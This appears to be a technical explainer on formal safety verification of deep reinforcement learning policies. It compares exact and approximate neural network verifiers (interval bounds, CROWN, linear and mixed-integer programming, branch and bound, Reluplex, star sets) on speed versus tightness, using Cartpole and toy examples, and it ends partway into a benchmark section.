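# Speed versus tightness in the safety verification of deep reinforcement learning policies

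## What does it mean to certify a learned policy, and what are speed and tightness?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and in deep reinforcement learning it is a neural network. Certifying a policy means proving, by calculating with the network itself instead of watching it run, that it acts safely in every state in a specified set. A verifier is a program that attempts this proof.

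A high average reward does not certify that a policy is stable or robust. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, note that robots often need assured stability and that air traffic control has to be robust. Verifiers differ in speed and in tightness, which is how close the bounds they compute are to the true values, and there is a trade-off between the two. Rough bounds may take seconds where an exact calculation takes hours, but they can also fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

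### One policy and one property

Cartpole is a standard task in the field, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole hinged to it upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In *PREMAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) analysed a typical policy for this task, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The network takes the four state values as input and outputs a score for each push, and the policy chooses the push with the higher score.

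Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, max(h, 0). A unit is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. As long as no unit switches, both scores are linear functions of the state, so the whole network is made up of linear pieces. Each piece is easy to analyse, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

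An alternative to proof is to test the policy in many states. But a continuous region contains infinitely many states, and the unsafe ones may take up very little of it. If they fill one millionth of the region, ten thousand tests at random states have a 99 per cent chance of missing all of them, and a million tests have about a 37 per cent chance. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses that a policy's own actions determine which states it meets. The running system could therefore keep returning to a region that random tests almost never hit. Falsification, a deliberate search for bad states, is better at finding bugs than random testing. Still, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) places it among the methods with weaker guarantees. That classification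 is right, since a search can miss unsafe states that exist.

A proof needs a precise statement to prove. Take the rule that the policy must not push left when the pole leans right. In those words the rule is actually wrong. One of the scenarios that Zhang and colleagues examine has the pole leaning slightly to the right while it swings back to the left, and there "push left" is the correct action. So the property has to fix the angular velocity too. Write x and v for the position and velocity of the cart, θ and ω for the angle and angular velocity of the pole (in radians, positive to the right), and L and R for the scores of the two pushes. With illustrative numbers, the property then consists of an input set X and a forbidden output set Y:

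- X = {(x, v, θ, ω) : −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.1, −0.1 ≤ v ≤ 0.1, 0.05 ≤ θ ≤ 0.10, 0.1 ≤ ω ≤ 0.3}
- Y = {(L, R) : L ≥ R}

X is a small four-dimensional box of states in which the pole leans right by roughly 3 to 6 degrees and is still falling. Y contains every output that leads to a push left, and ties count as unsafe as a precaution. The policy has the property if no state in X produces an output in Y.

Verifiers take their input in much this form. In their main annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), a property file describes what a counterexample would look like, and the verifier must either produce one or show that none exists (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Notation varies between papers. Landers and Doryab use Y for the allowed outputs, while Marzari and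 colleagues use it for the unsafe ones but then list the safe condition under Y in their navigation example.

### Four outcomes, and which way the errors go

A verifier run on the Cartpole property can end in four ways. It can return "safe", return "unsafe" with a counterexample (a state in the box where the policy pushes left), return "unknown" if its calculation finishes without determining whether the property holds, or hit the time limit.

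A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe policy safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches "safe" or "unsafe". An exact verifier is both, for the mathematical model it is given. An approximate verifier computes bounds in place of the exact answer and may therefore end with "unknown". (Some methods sample states instead and offer a probabilistic guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence and allows a stated share of error.)

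A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has enough time. Under a five-minute limit, an exact verifier that needs six minutes is no more useful on that question than an approximate one that stops without an answer after a second. Many tools also have features of both kinds. PyRAT, one of the 2025 entrants, computes over-approximations, which are sets that contain all the true outputs and possibly more, but it becomes complete for ReLU networks by repeatedly splitting the problem.

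An approximate verifier may return "unknown" for a safe policy, but it never returns "safe" for an unsafe one. Let the margin R − L be the amount by which the push to the right exceeds the push to the left. The policy is safe on the box exactly when the smallest margin anywhere in the box is above zero. An exact verifier determines whether the smallest margin is above zero. An approximate verifier computes a number b that is guaranteed to be no larger than the smallest margin, and returns "safe" only if b is positive. Otherwise it returns "unknown", because the smallest margin could still be positive when b is not.

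Suppose the smallest margin is 0.2, so the policy is safe. A tight method might compute b = 0.1, which proves it. A loose method might compute b = −0.3, which is also a valid bound but doesn't show whether the policy is safe. Now suppose the smallest margin is −0.05, so the policy pushes left somewhere in the box. Every valid b is then −0.05 or less, however loose the method. Loose bounds can therefore leave a safe policy unproven, but they cannot produce a false proof as long as they are valid. Rounding errors and programming bugs can make a computed bound invalid.

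A negative b does not prove that the policy is unsafe either. The verifier can return "unsafe" only if it finds an actual counterexample or if the whole computed output set lies inside the forbidden set, a case that Marzari and colleagues include in their definition. If it can prove neither safety nor danger, it returns "unknown". Landers and Doryab give the example of an agent that must prefer left to right. If the left score lies between 0.25 and 1.5 and the right score between 0.3 and 1.9, the intervals overlap, so the verifier cannot determine which score is higher.

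The scoring of VNN-COMP 2025 reflects the same priorities. A correct "safe" or "unsafe" result earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and an "unknown", a crash or a timeout earned none. When tools disagreed, the tool that reported a violation had to prove it, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while there is no such quick check for a "safe" result.

### Three questions under one name

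The input box and the forbidden output define only one of the questions called policy verification. Marzari and colleagues describe the literature as fragmented, with methods that aim at different notions of correctness. These differences cause much confusion about speed and tightness.

The Cartpole property as written calls for a single-decision check, which tests whether one decision of the policy is safe for every state in the box, without modeling the physics of the cart. The natural measure of speed is the time per query, with a limit after which the query counts as a timeout. For many queries, Marzari and colleagues plot cumulative time against the number of properties verified. Such figures need careful reading because an average over solved queries leaves out the time spent on timeouts. If a tool solves 90 of 100 queries in one second each and reaches a 300-second limit on the other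 ten, it averages one second per solved query but takes 3,090 seconds in total.

Competition rankings are a poor guide to speed. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* that the competition gave two bonus points to the fastest tool on each solved instance and one to the second fastest, treating all times under a second as equal. The 2025 rules dropped this bonus, so a high place that year shows that a tool solved many instances within the time limit, but not how quickly.

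Tightness, for a single-decision check, is the gap between the computed bound and the true smallest margin. In the example above, the gap is 0.1 for the tight method and 0.5 for the loose one. Measuring it requires the exact answer, which nobody has for large networks, so researchers usually report the share of properties that end in "unknown" instead. Landers and Doryab list both measures among the standard ones, along with verification time.

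One can also ask where in the box the policy acts unsafely. The answer is no longer a verdict but a region, the preimage of the forbidden output: all states in X at which L ≥ R. Zhang and colleagues approximate preimages by sets of polytopes, regions with flat faces, and measure tightness by the ratio

coverage = volume of the computed region / volume of the true preimage.

An under-approximation lies inside the true preimage, so its coverage ratio is at most 1. For an over-approximation, the ratio is at least 1, and smaller is better. Speed is the time the method takes to reach a target coverage, so a time is hard to interpret without its target.

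Whether an under-approximation or an over-approximation is the cautious choice depends on which set of states is being approximated. An under-approximation of the safe states is cautious because it contains only states proven safe. An under-approximation of the unsafe states contains only proven failures but may miss others, so a method that must exclude every unsafe state needs an over-approximation of them.

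The remaining question is whether the pole can ever fall. Answering it takes a closed-loop check, which follows the policy and a model of the environment together over many time steps, since each push changes the state in which the policy makes its next decision. Even for Cartpole, the question has several versions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) checks whether the pole is upright, within a tolerance, at the end of a fixed number of steps. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), wanted a proof that the pole never drops below a certain height. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) requires the angle and the cart's position to stay within limits for unlimited time. A policy could pass the first test even if the pole swung wildly in the middle of the run,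 but that swing would fail the other two.

The speed of a closed-loop check is the time the whole run takes, which is meaningful only alongside the number of steps. Its tightness is measured by the width of the computed reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time. If the true angles after 20 steps span 0.1 radians and the computed ones span 0.3, the computed set is three times as wide as the true set in that dimension. When the true set can't be computed, the share of "unknown" verdicts again serves as a substitute measure. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* reports runtimes alongside verdicts of "true", "unknown" and "false" for a series of angle limits.

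The answer to one verification question does not determine the answer to another. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be locally robust at every time step and still violate safety later, because small errors compound. Conversely, a policy that pushes left once while the pole falls right fails the single-decision check but may well recover on the next step and keep the pole up indefinitely.

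### No exchange rate between the measures

A given gap between bounds does not correspond to a fixed share of "unknown" results, and 95 per cent coverage does not correspond to a fixed width of the reachable set. For example, multiplying all the weights and constants in the last layer of the Cartpole network by ten makes every score and every gap ten times larger but leaves the policy's behaviour unchanged. Even within one network, a gap of 0.5 still allows a proof where the smallest margin is 2 but prevents one where it is 0.2. Converting gaps into a share of "unknown" results would require knowing the margins, which would already settle what the verifier is trying to prove.

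A verdict on whether a property holds can't be converted into a coverage percentage, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues compared their preimage method, PREMAP, with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had won VNN-COMP, on the same tasks. On a Cartpole box with a narrow range of angular velocities, α,β-CROWN proved the property in 3.3 seconds, and PREMAP covered 100 per cent of the preimage of the correct action in 1.1 seconds. On a wider box, α,β-CROWN found the property violated in 6.9 seconds, and PREMAP reached 94.9 per cent coverage in 3.6 seconds.

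This last figure, about 95 per cent, is a share of the states on which the policy acts correctly, not of the whole box. The box may also contain many states on which the policy acts incorrectly. With the same coverage, the computed region would prove about 94 per cent of the box safe if the policy were correct on 99 per cent of it, but only about 38 per cent if the policy were correct on 40 per cent.

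The comparison also included a classifier of handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP reported 100 per cent coverage in 3 seconds. PREMAP's result falls slightly short of a proof, because it estimates the volume of the true preimage from random points, which could miss a small region of misclassified inputs. Four tasks are too few to rank the two methods, but they show that two reasonable measures can give different results for the same network.

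The link between coverage and closed-loop safety is even weaker, because coverage weights all states in the box equally by volume, whereas a running system visits some of them constantly and others never. The 5 per cent of safe states that a preimage method fails to prove safe may be states that the cart never enters, or states that every run passes through. Only a closed-loop check can distinguish these cases, and it gives its result in radians and metres for a particular time step and set of starting states.

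## How do exact and approximate verifiers work, and where does the time go?

ReLU networks are hard to verify because some units switch between on and off within the input box. A verifier loses no precision on a unit that stays on, or stays off, over the whole box. Only an unstable unit, one whose input takes both signs, has a bend inside the box. A verifier can enclose the bend between simple bounds, which is fast but loose, or treat the two sides of the bend as separate cases, which is exact but may double the work with every unstable unit.

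A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show both effects:

- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1
- z₁ = ReLU(h₁) and z₂ = ReLU(h₂)
- y = z₁ + z₂

The property that y never exceeds 2.5 holds because the true maximum is 2. With both units on, y equals 2x₁. With only one on, y equals h₁ or h₂, and neither can exceed 2. With both off, y is zero. Listing every case like this is impractical for most real policies. The 128 hidden units of the Cartpole network have 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns, about 3 × 10³⁸, although most of them correspond to no state.

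### Interval arithmetic

The fastest method passes a lower and an upper bound through the network, layer by layer. A weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper bound and every input with a negative weight is at its lower bound. ReLU then maps a range [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example, h₁ and h₂ both range over [−2, 2], so z₁ and z₂ range over [0, 2] and y over [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 exceeds the limit of 2.5, so the verifier returns "unknown".

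The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. Each hidden unit's range is exact, but the bound on y is loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when both depend on x₂. For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2, but the first requires x₂ = 1 and the second x₂ = −1. The error grows in deeper networks because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before.

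### Linear bounds: CROWN and α-CROWN

CROWN preserves some of this dependence by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of numbers. For an unstable unit with input range l < 0 < u, the lines are

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α between 0 and 1 keeps it below the graph.

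*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the calculation then runs backwards from the output. It starts with the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative one with its lower line. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the layer before, and repeats both steps until only the inputs remain. The result is one linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box follows from the signs of its coefficients.

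In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h/2 + 1 for both units. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which they could not do with intervals, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. That is still too loose to verify a limit of 2.5.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training. But the lines depend on l and u, and the tightest way to get these ranges is to run the same procedure for every unit in every earlier layer, which takes much of the time. In the Cartpole network, interval arithmetic alone gives exact ranges for the first 64 units, because those units take weighted sums of the network's inputs. Each of the 64 units in the second layer needs its own backward passes, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

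The optimised version, α-CROWN, adjusts the lower slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without affecting soundness. For the lower bound on y, setting α = 1/2 for both units makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, as in some methods older than CROWN, and gives y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1. Setting α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. The upper bound stays at 3 because it depends only on the upper lines. In deeper networks, coefficients of both signs usually occur, so the lower slopes affect both bounds.

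### Linear programming over the triangle

The lines z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l) form a triangle around the bend. CROWN uses only one of the two lower lines for each unit. A linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, can use both lower lines of every unit at once, together with all the equations that connect the layers. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that CROWN and several related methods are quick, greedy ways to bound the solution of such a program.

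For the example, the linear program also gives 3. One solution is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 1 and z₁ = z₂ = 1.5. A real ReLU unit with input 1 outputs 1, but the program allows an output of 1.5 because the point (1, 1.5) lies on the top edge of the triangle.

In larger networks, the linear program is tighter than CROWN but much slower. Getting the tightest ranges means solving two programs for each unit, one for its lower bound and one for its upper bound. For the Cartpole network, that is 128 programs for the second hidden layer, plus one for the margin between the two pushes. Salman and colleagues did this for classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour images. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time in total.

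The table below shows part of their results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. The first figure in each row is the share of test images for which an attack found a small harmful change to the pixels. The other figures are proven upper limits on the share for which such a change exists, so lower is better.

| Training | Largest pixel change | Attack found | Mixed-integer programming | Linear programs | Fast greedy bounds |
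|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With the relaxation itself | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, linear programming lowers the limit by about ten percentage points but leaves it far above the mixed-integer figure. The mixed-integer figures in those rows are not exact either, because the solver reached its one-hour time limit on some images. In the last row, where training had already made the network easy to bound, the solver finished every image and found a true value of 14.45 per cent, and the fast bounds were within four percentage points of it. These networks are image classifiers with hundreds of inputs, so the sizes of the gaps don't carry over to control policies, but the ranking of the methods does because it follows from how they work.

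### Why no choice of slopes gets below 3

No straight line can give an upper bound below 3. Any line that stays above ReLU from h = −2 to h = 2 must be at least 0 at the left end and at least 2 at the right end, so it is at least 1.5 at h = 1, three quarters of the way across. Both units have input 1 at the state x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, so the bound on y there is at least 3. The bound for the whole box must cover this state, so it is also at least 3.

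Changing α doesn't affect this argument, because α moves only the lower line. The input ranges can't be tightened either, because h₁ and h₂ actually reach −2 and 2. A curved upper bound also fails if it is concave, as a linear or convex program requires.

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They proved that it applies to every method that replaces each nonlinear function with convex bounds on that function alone. These include dual methods, which assign a weight to each constraint and optimise the weights instead of the states. Under mild conditions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from the relaxation, so changing the algorithm can speed up the calculation but cannot tighten the bound beyond this limit.

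### Reasoning about more than one bend at a time

The barrier depends on treating a unit as a function of its sum h alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja and Anderson, 2020) instead bounds a unit as a function of all the inputs in its sum. In the example, x₁ is at most 1 and 1 + x₂ is never negative, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂. Similarly, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. The two bounds add up to 2, which is the exact answer. Tjandraatmadja and Anderson report that their relaxation verified significantly more instances than similar algorithms for a modest increase in computation.

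Constraining several units together is another way past the barrier. The separate upper lines add up to z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, but the joint constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 is also valid and again gives a maximum of 2. It holds because |h₁| + |h₂| never exceeds 2, so the two inputs can't both be large. The triangles allow every combination of h₁ and h₂ in a square, but the network can produce only those in a diamond inside it.

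The first method of this type, k-ReLU, considers up to k unstable units together, as Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) explain in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*. The amount of computation rises steeply with k, because k units can have 2ᵏ on-off patterns that the joint constraint has to cover.

Quadratic constraints also trade speed for tightness. The three conditions z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0 describe a single ReLU unit exactly, but a verifier has to relax the products to get a problem it can solve, which loses precision. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, reduce this loss by coupling blocks of ReLU units and tightening their ranges. They note that adding constraints tightens the computed set but makes the later analysis require more computation.

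Joint reasoning still does not make a verifier exact. Mao and colleagues proved that even the best possible convex relaxation of each whole layer gives inexact bounds on some networks. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum on this shape is 1. A convex relaxation must also include the space between the spikes, which contains the point (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the computed lower bound is 0 or less. In other networks, the gap between the computed bound and the true minimum can be arbitrarily large. Relaxations that span any fixed number of layers have the same weakness.

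Mao and colleagues also show that rewriting the network with extra units, or cutting the input region into convex pieces, restores exactness. Cutting requires fewer pieces when the verifier relaxes units jointly than when it relaxes them one at a time. A verifier can therefore use its time to compute tighter bounds or to check more pieces.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound starts with a bound that is quick to compute and splits the problem only where that bound is too loose to prove the property. In a ReLU network, the natural split is on the sign of an unstable unit's input. Once the sign is fixed, the unit is linear and no longer needs the triangle relaxation. The example works as follows with CROWN bounds.

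| Computation | Case | Linear bound on y | Maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no split | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split on h₁ |
| 2 | h₁ ≥ 0 | (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | split on h₂ |
| 3 | h₁ ≤ 0 | 0 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | proved |
| 4 | h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 | proved |
| 5 | h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | proved |

Together, the five bound computations prove what a single computation could not. The process must end because a network whose units all have fixed signs is linear, so its bound is exact. With k unstable units, there are at most 2ᵏ final cases.

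In α,β-CROWN, the β stands for additional multipliers that include the sign conditions, such as h₁ ≥ 0, in the bound. The example doesn't need them because every maximum in the table occurs at a state that satisfies its conditions.

For a network this small, checking the four on-off patterns would have been quicker than running five computations. Branch and bound saves time only when it can close a case before splitting it fully, as it did for h₁ ≤ 0. With 20 unstable units there are about a million patterns, and closing one case after five splits removes 32,768 of them. The running time is the number of cases multiplied by the time per bound. Looser bounds make each case faster to process but leave more cases open.

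A verifier can also split the input box, and Li and colleagues do this for control problems, which often have few inputs. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges, which make the triangles thinner and stabilise some units. One of their rules multiplies the size of each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then splits the input with the largest product. In the example the bound is x₁ + 2, so the rule splits x₁. The left half gets a bound of 1.33 and the right half 2.67. Splitting the right half again gives bounds of 1.8 and 2.4. The proof again takes five computations.

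Input splitting takes more computations as the limit gets closer to the true maximum, but splitting on signs does not. For a limit of 2.1, splitting x₁ in halves takes eleven computations. For a limit of exactly 2, it never finishes, because the bound for the slice next to x₁ = 1 stays slightly above 2 however thin the slice becomes. Splitting on signs settles both limits with the same five computations as before. However, input splitting also works for functions such as tanh and sine, and for products of variables, which no finite set of sign cases can make linear.

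Most of the practical speed comes from parallel computing. Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of small boxes at once on a graphics processor. They argue that mixed-integer and satisfiability solvers scale worse because they make little use of such hardware. Several of these researchers develop α,β-CROWN, but their argument is plausible because a CROWN bound consists of matrix multiplications, which run well on graphics processors.

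### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. For each unstable unit it adds a variable a that may only be 0 (off) or 1 (on), with four constraints:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ h, z ≤ ua, z ≤ h − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force z = h. If a = 0, the first and third force z = 0. The solver then maximises y over all states and all on-off choices.

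The solver begins by allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, the constraints on each unit become z ≤ 2a and z ≤ h + 2(1 − a). Setting a to (h + 2)/4 allows the largest z and gives z ≤ h/2 + 1. This is the top edge of the triangle again, so the solver also starts from a bound of 3. It then solves one linear program with a₁ = 0 and another with a₁ = 1, and does the same for a₂ where necessary. In the example, it can follow the same five steps as the table above.

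The difference is that each step solves a whole linear program, which takes far longer than a backward pass but can give a tighter bound, so fewer steps may be enough. The time also depends strongly on the network. The digit classifiers above all had 200 hidden units, but the solver finished every image within the hour only for those trained with the relaxation. A finished run is exact apart from rounding inside the solver, while one that hits its time limit leaves a gap, as in the first two rows of the earlier table.

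### Satisfiability solving: Reluplex and Marabou

A satisfiability solver searches directly for a counterexample, which is a set of values for all the variables that satisfies both the network's equations and y > 2.5. It stops when it finds one or proves that none exists.

Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) extends the simplex method for linear programs, and Marabou is its successor. The solver first treats each unit's ReLU input h and output z as separate variables and satisfies only the linear constraints. It then looks for units where z differs from ReLU(h) and tries to repair them one at a time. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing, so it may never split some unstable units.

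In the example, the solver might start from x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and z₁ = z₂ = 1.5, which gives y = 3 but violates both ReLU conditions. Lowering z₁ and z₂ to their correct value of 1 reduces y to 2, so the assignment is no longer a counterexample. After some failed repairs, the solver splits on h₁. If h₁ ≤ 0, then z₁ = 0 and z₂ is at most 2, so y can't exceed 2.5. If h₁ ≥ 0, a split on h₂ leaves y = 2x₁ or y = x₁ + x₂, neither of which can exceed 2.5. No cases remain, so the solver reports that the property holds.

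The running time depends on the simplex steps and, above all, on the number of splits. Salman and colleagues write that Reluplex could take several hours to find the smallest harmful change to one input of a network with 5 inputs, 5 outputs and 300 units. This figure applies to the first generation of these tools.

### Exact and approximate star sets

The methods so far compute a bound or search for a counterexample. Star sets compute the entire set of outputs. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) define a star by a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients:

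{c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d}.

(These α are coordinates and have nothing to do with the slopes in α-CROWN.)

A layer's weights change only the centre and the basis vectors, not the constraints, so the linear part of each layer takes little compute. For the ReLU part, the algorithm first solves linear programs to find which units are unstable. It then splits the star in two at each unstable unit, and in the half where the unit is off it sets that coordinate to zero.

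In the example, the input box is a star with α₁ = x₁ and α₂ = x₂. The first unit splits it along α₁ + α₂ = 0, and the second splits both halves along α₁ − α₂ = 0. This gives four stars, on which y equals 2α₁, α₁ + α₂, α₁ − α₂ and 0. Their combined output range is exactly 0 to 2. All four stars still use the original coordinates, so each output remains linked to the inputs that produce it.

The time goes into processing the stars, whose number can double at every unstable unit. When a policy acts repectedly, every star from one time step becomes a starting set for the next, and the number can multiply again. An approximate version can replace each split with the triangle, which adds one coordinate per unstable unit and returns the example's bound to 3. Tran and colleagues instead save time by keeping the network calculation exact but enclosing all the stars in a single box after each time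 step.

The test case was an emergency braking system whose learned controller had ReLU layers of 50 and 30 units. The exact version took 12.5 seconds over 5 time steps and 831 seconds over 50, while the approximate version took 10.1 and 104 seconds. The approximate version's error was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small after that. The starting set was narrow, though, with half a metre of uncertainty in distance and 0.3 metres per second in speed, so a larger set could lead to larger errors.

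### What NP-hardness means for small control networks

All the exact methods can take exponential time, and there is a theoretical reason to think that no algorithm will avoid this for every network. The question "Does any state in the box violate the property?" is in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a counterexample. The question is also NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most computer scientists think that is impossible. Proving that the property holds is the complementary problem, so it is called coNP-hard.

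The hardness result has become stronger over time. Katz and colleagues proved it for networks with one hidden layer and more outputs than inputs, and Weng and colleagues proved it for networks with a single output but any number of layers. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) showed that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) illustrates the reason by turning a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a set, where a typical clause is "A or B or C". Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause becomes four ReLU units. For "A or B or C", three of the units compute ReLU(A − 1/2), ReLU(B − 1/2) and ReLU(C − 1/2),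 each with weight 2/3, so every true variable adds 1/3. The fourth computes ReLU((A + B + C)/3 − 1/3) with weight −1, which subtracts any excess over 1/3. A clause therefore contributes 1/3 if at least one of its variables is true, and 0 if none is.

Soltanalian proves that inputs between 0 and 1 never produce a higher output than the best true-or-false assignment. With m clauses, the maximum output is m/3 if the puzzle has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. An exact verifier that checks whether the output can exceed a limit between these two values therefore also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

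Networks that encode logic puzzles can be hard to verify even when their weights don't fit together perfectly. Soltanalian added independent random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of about 0.0005, and proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier has an expected running time that grows only polynomially for all networks of this kind. The theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training isn't designed to encode logic puzzles, and worst-case hardness doesn't predict how long it will take to verify a particular policy.

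The time needed for exact verification depends heavily on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n units each has on the order of nᴸᵈ linear pieces. An exact verifier can go through these pieces one by one, and if d and L are fixed, their number grows only polynomially with the width n.

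A policy with the four Cartpole inputs and a single hidden layer of 64 units has at most 679,121 linear pieces, compared with 2⁶⁴ possible on-off patterns. Its largest output on a box always occurs at a corner of some piece. Soltanalian used this to maximise networks with 3 inputs and 32 units exactly, by checking 8,436 candidate corners. With 4 inputs and 64 units, there are about one million candidates, which an ordinary computer can evaluate in seconds.

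A second hidden layer of 64 units raises the estimate to 64⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ pieces, too many to list. If the 300-unit network that took Reluplex hours has six hidden layers of 50 units, as aircraft collision-avoidance networks do, the estimate is about 10⁵¹. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a common assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, listing the pieces is essentially the best method in the worst case. Neither the number of inputs nor the number of layers can be removed from the exponent. With enough layers, the problem is NP-hard even for a network with one input.

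So NP-hardness does not rule out exact verification of small control networks, but verification may still be slow. These estimates count pieces over the whole input space, while a property usually concerns a small box in which most units never switch. The size of the box can therefore matter as much as the size of the network. For example, if only 12 of the Cartpole network's 128 units are unstable on the box, there are at most 4,096 cases to check.

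### Exact or approximate, depending on the time limit

Modern verifiers combine several of these methods in one run. Li and colleagues describe the usual sequence in α,β-CROWN. The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If this fails, it computes bounds once, without splitting. If the bounds are inconclusive, it begins branch and bound and continues until it has an answer or runs out of time.

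In the example, the limit on y determines the stage at which the verifier can stop. If the limit is 1.9, the gradient search soon reaches x₁ = 1, where y = 2, which disproves the property. The search uses many starting points because it would get stuck if it started where both units are off and the gradient is zero. If the limit is 3.2, the first CROWN bound of 3 proves the property. Only limits from 2 up to just below 3 need splitting, which tightens the bounds. The closer the limit is to the true maximum, the tighter the bounds have to be.

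The program is an approximate verifier if the user stops it after the first bound, and an exact one if the user lets it split on signs for as long as necessary. Marzari and colleagues accordingly list α,β-CROWN as complete, with the reservation that some methods in their table are complete only when combined with exhaustive branching or linear programming solvers.

An interrupted run still yields a valid bound, which is the largest bound among the cases that are still open or already proved. But it gives little indication of how much time is left. In the example, the bound is 3 after the first computation, still 3 after the third, and 2 after the fifth, when the proof is complete.

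## Which verifiers are faster when single decisions of a policy are checked?

For small control policies, exact verifiers answer most single-decision queries in under a second, so an approximate verifier can save little time. At VNN-COMP 2022, six complete tools each answered at least 294 of 296 queries about Cartpole, Lunar Lander and Dubins Rejoin policies. The tools differed in speed mostly because of a few hard queries and their startup times.

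### The benchmark policies

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks have been a standard benchmark since Katz and colleagues used them to test Reluplex in 2017. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. It outputs a score for each of five advisories ("clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score. Engineers trained the networks to reproduce a large precomputed table rather than by trial and error, but this does not change how a verifier checks them.

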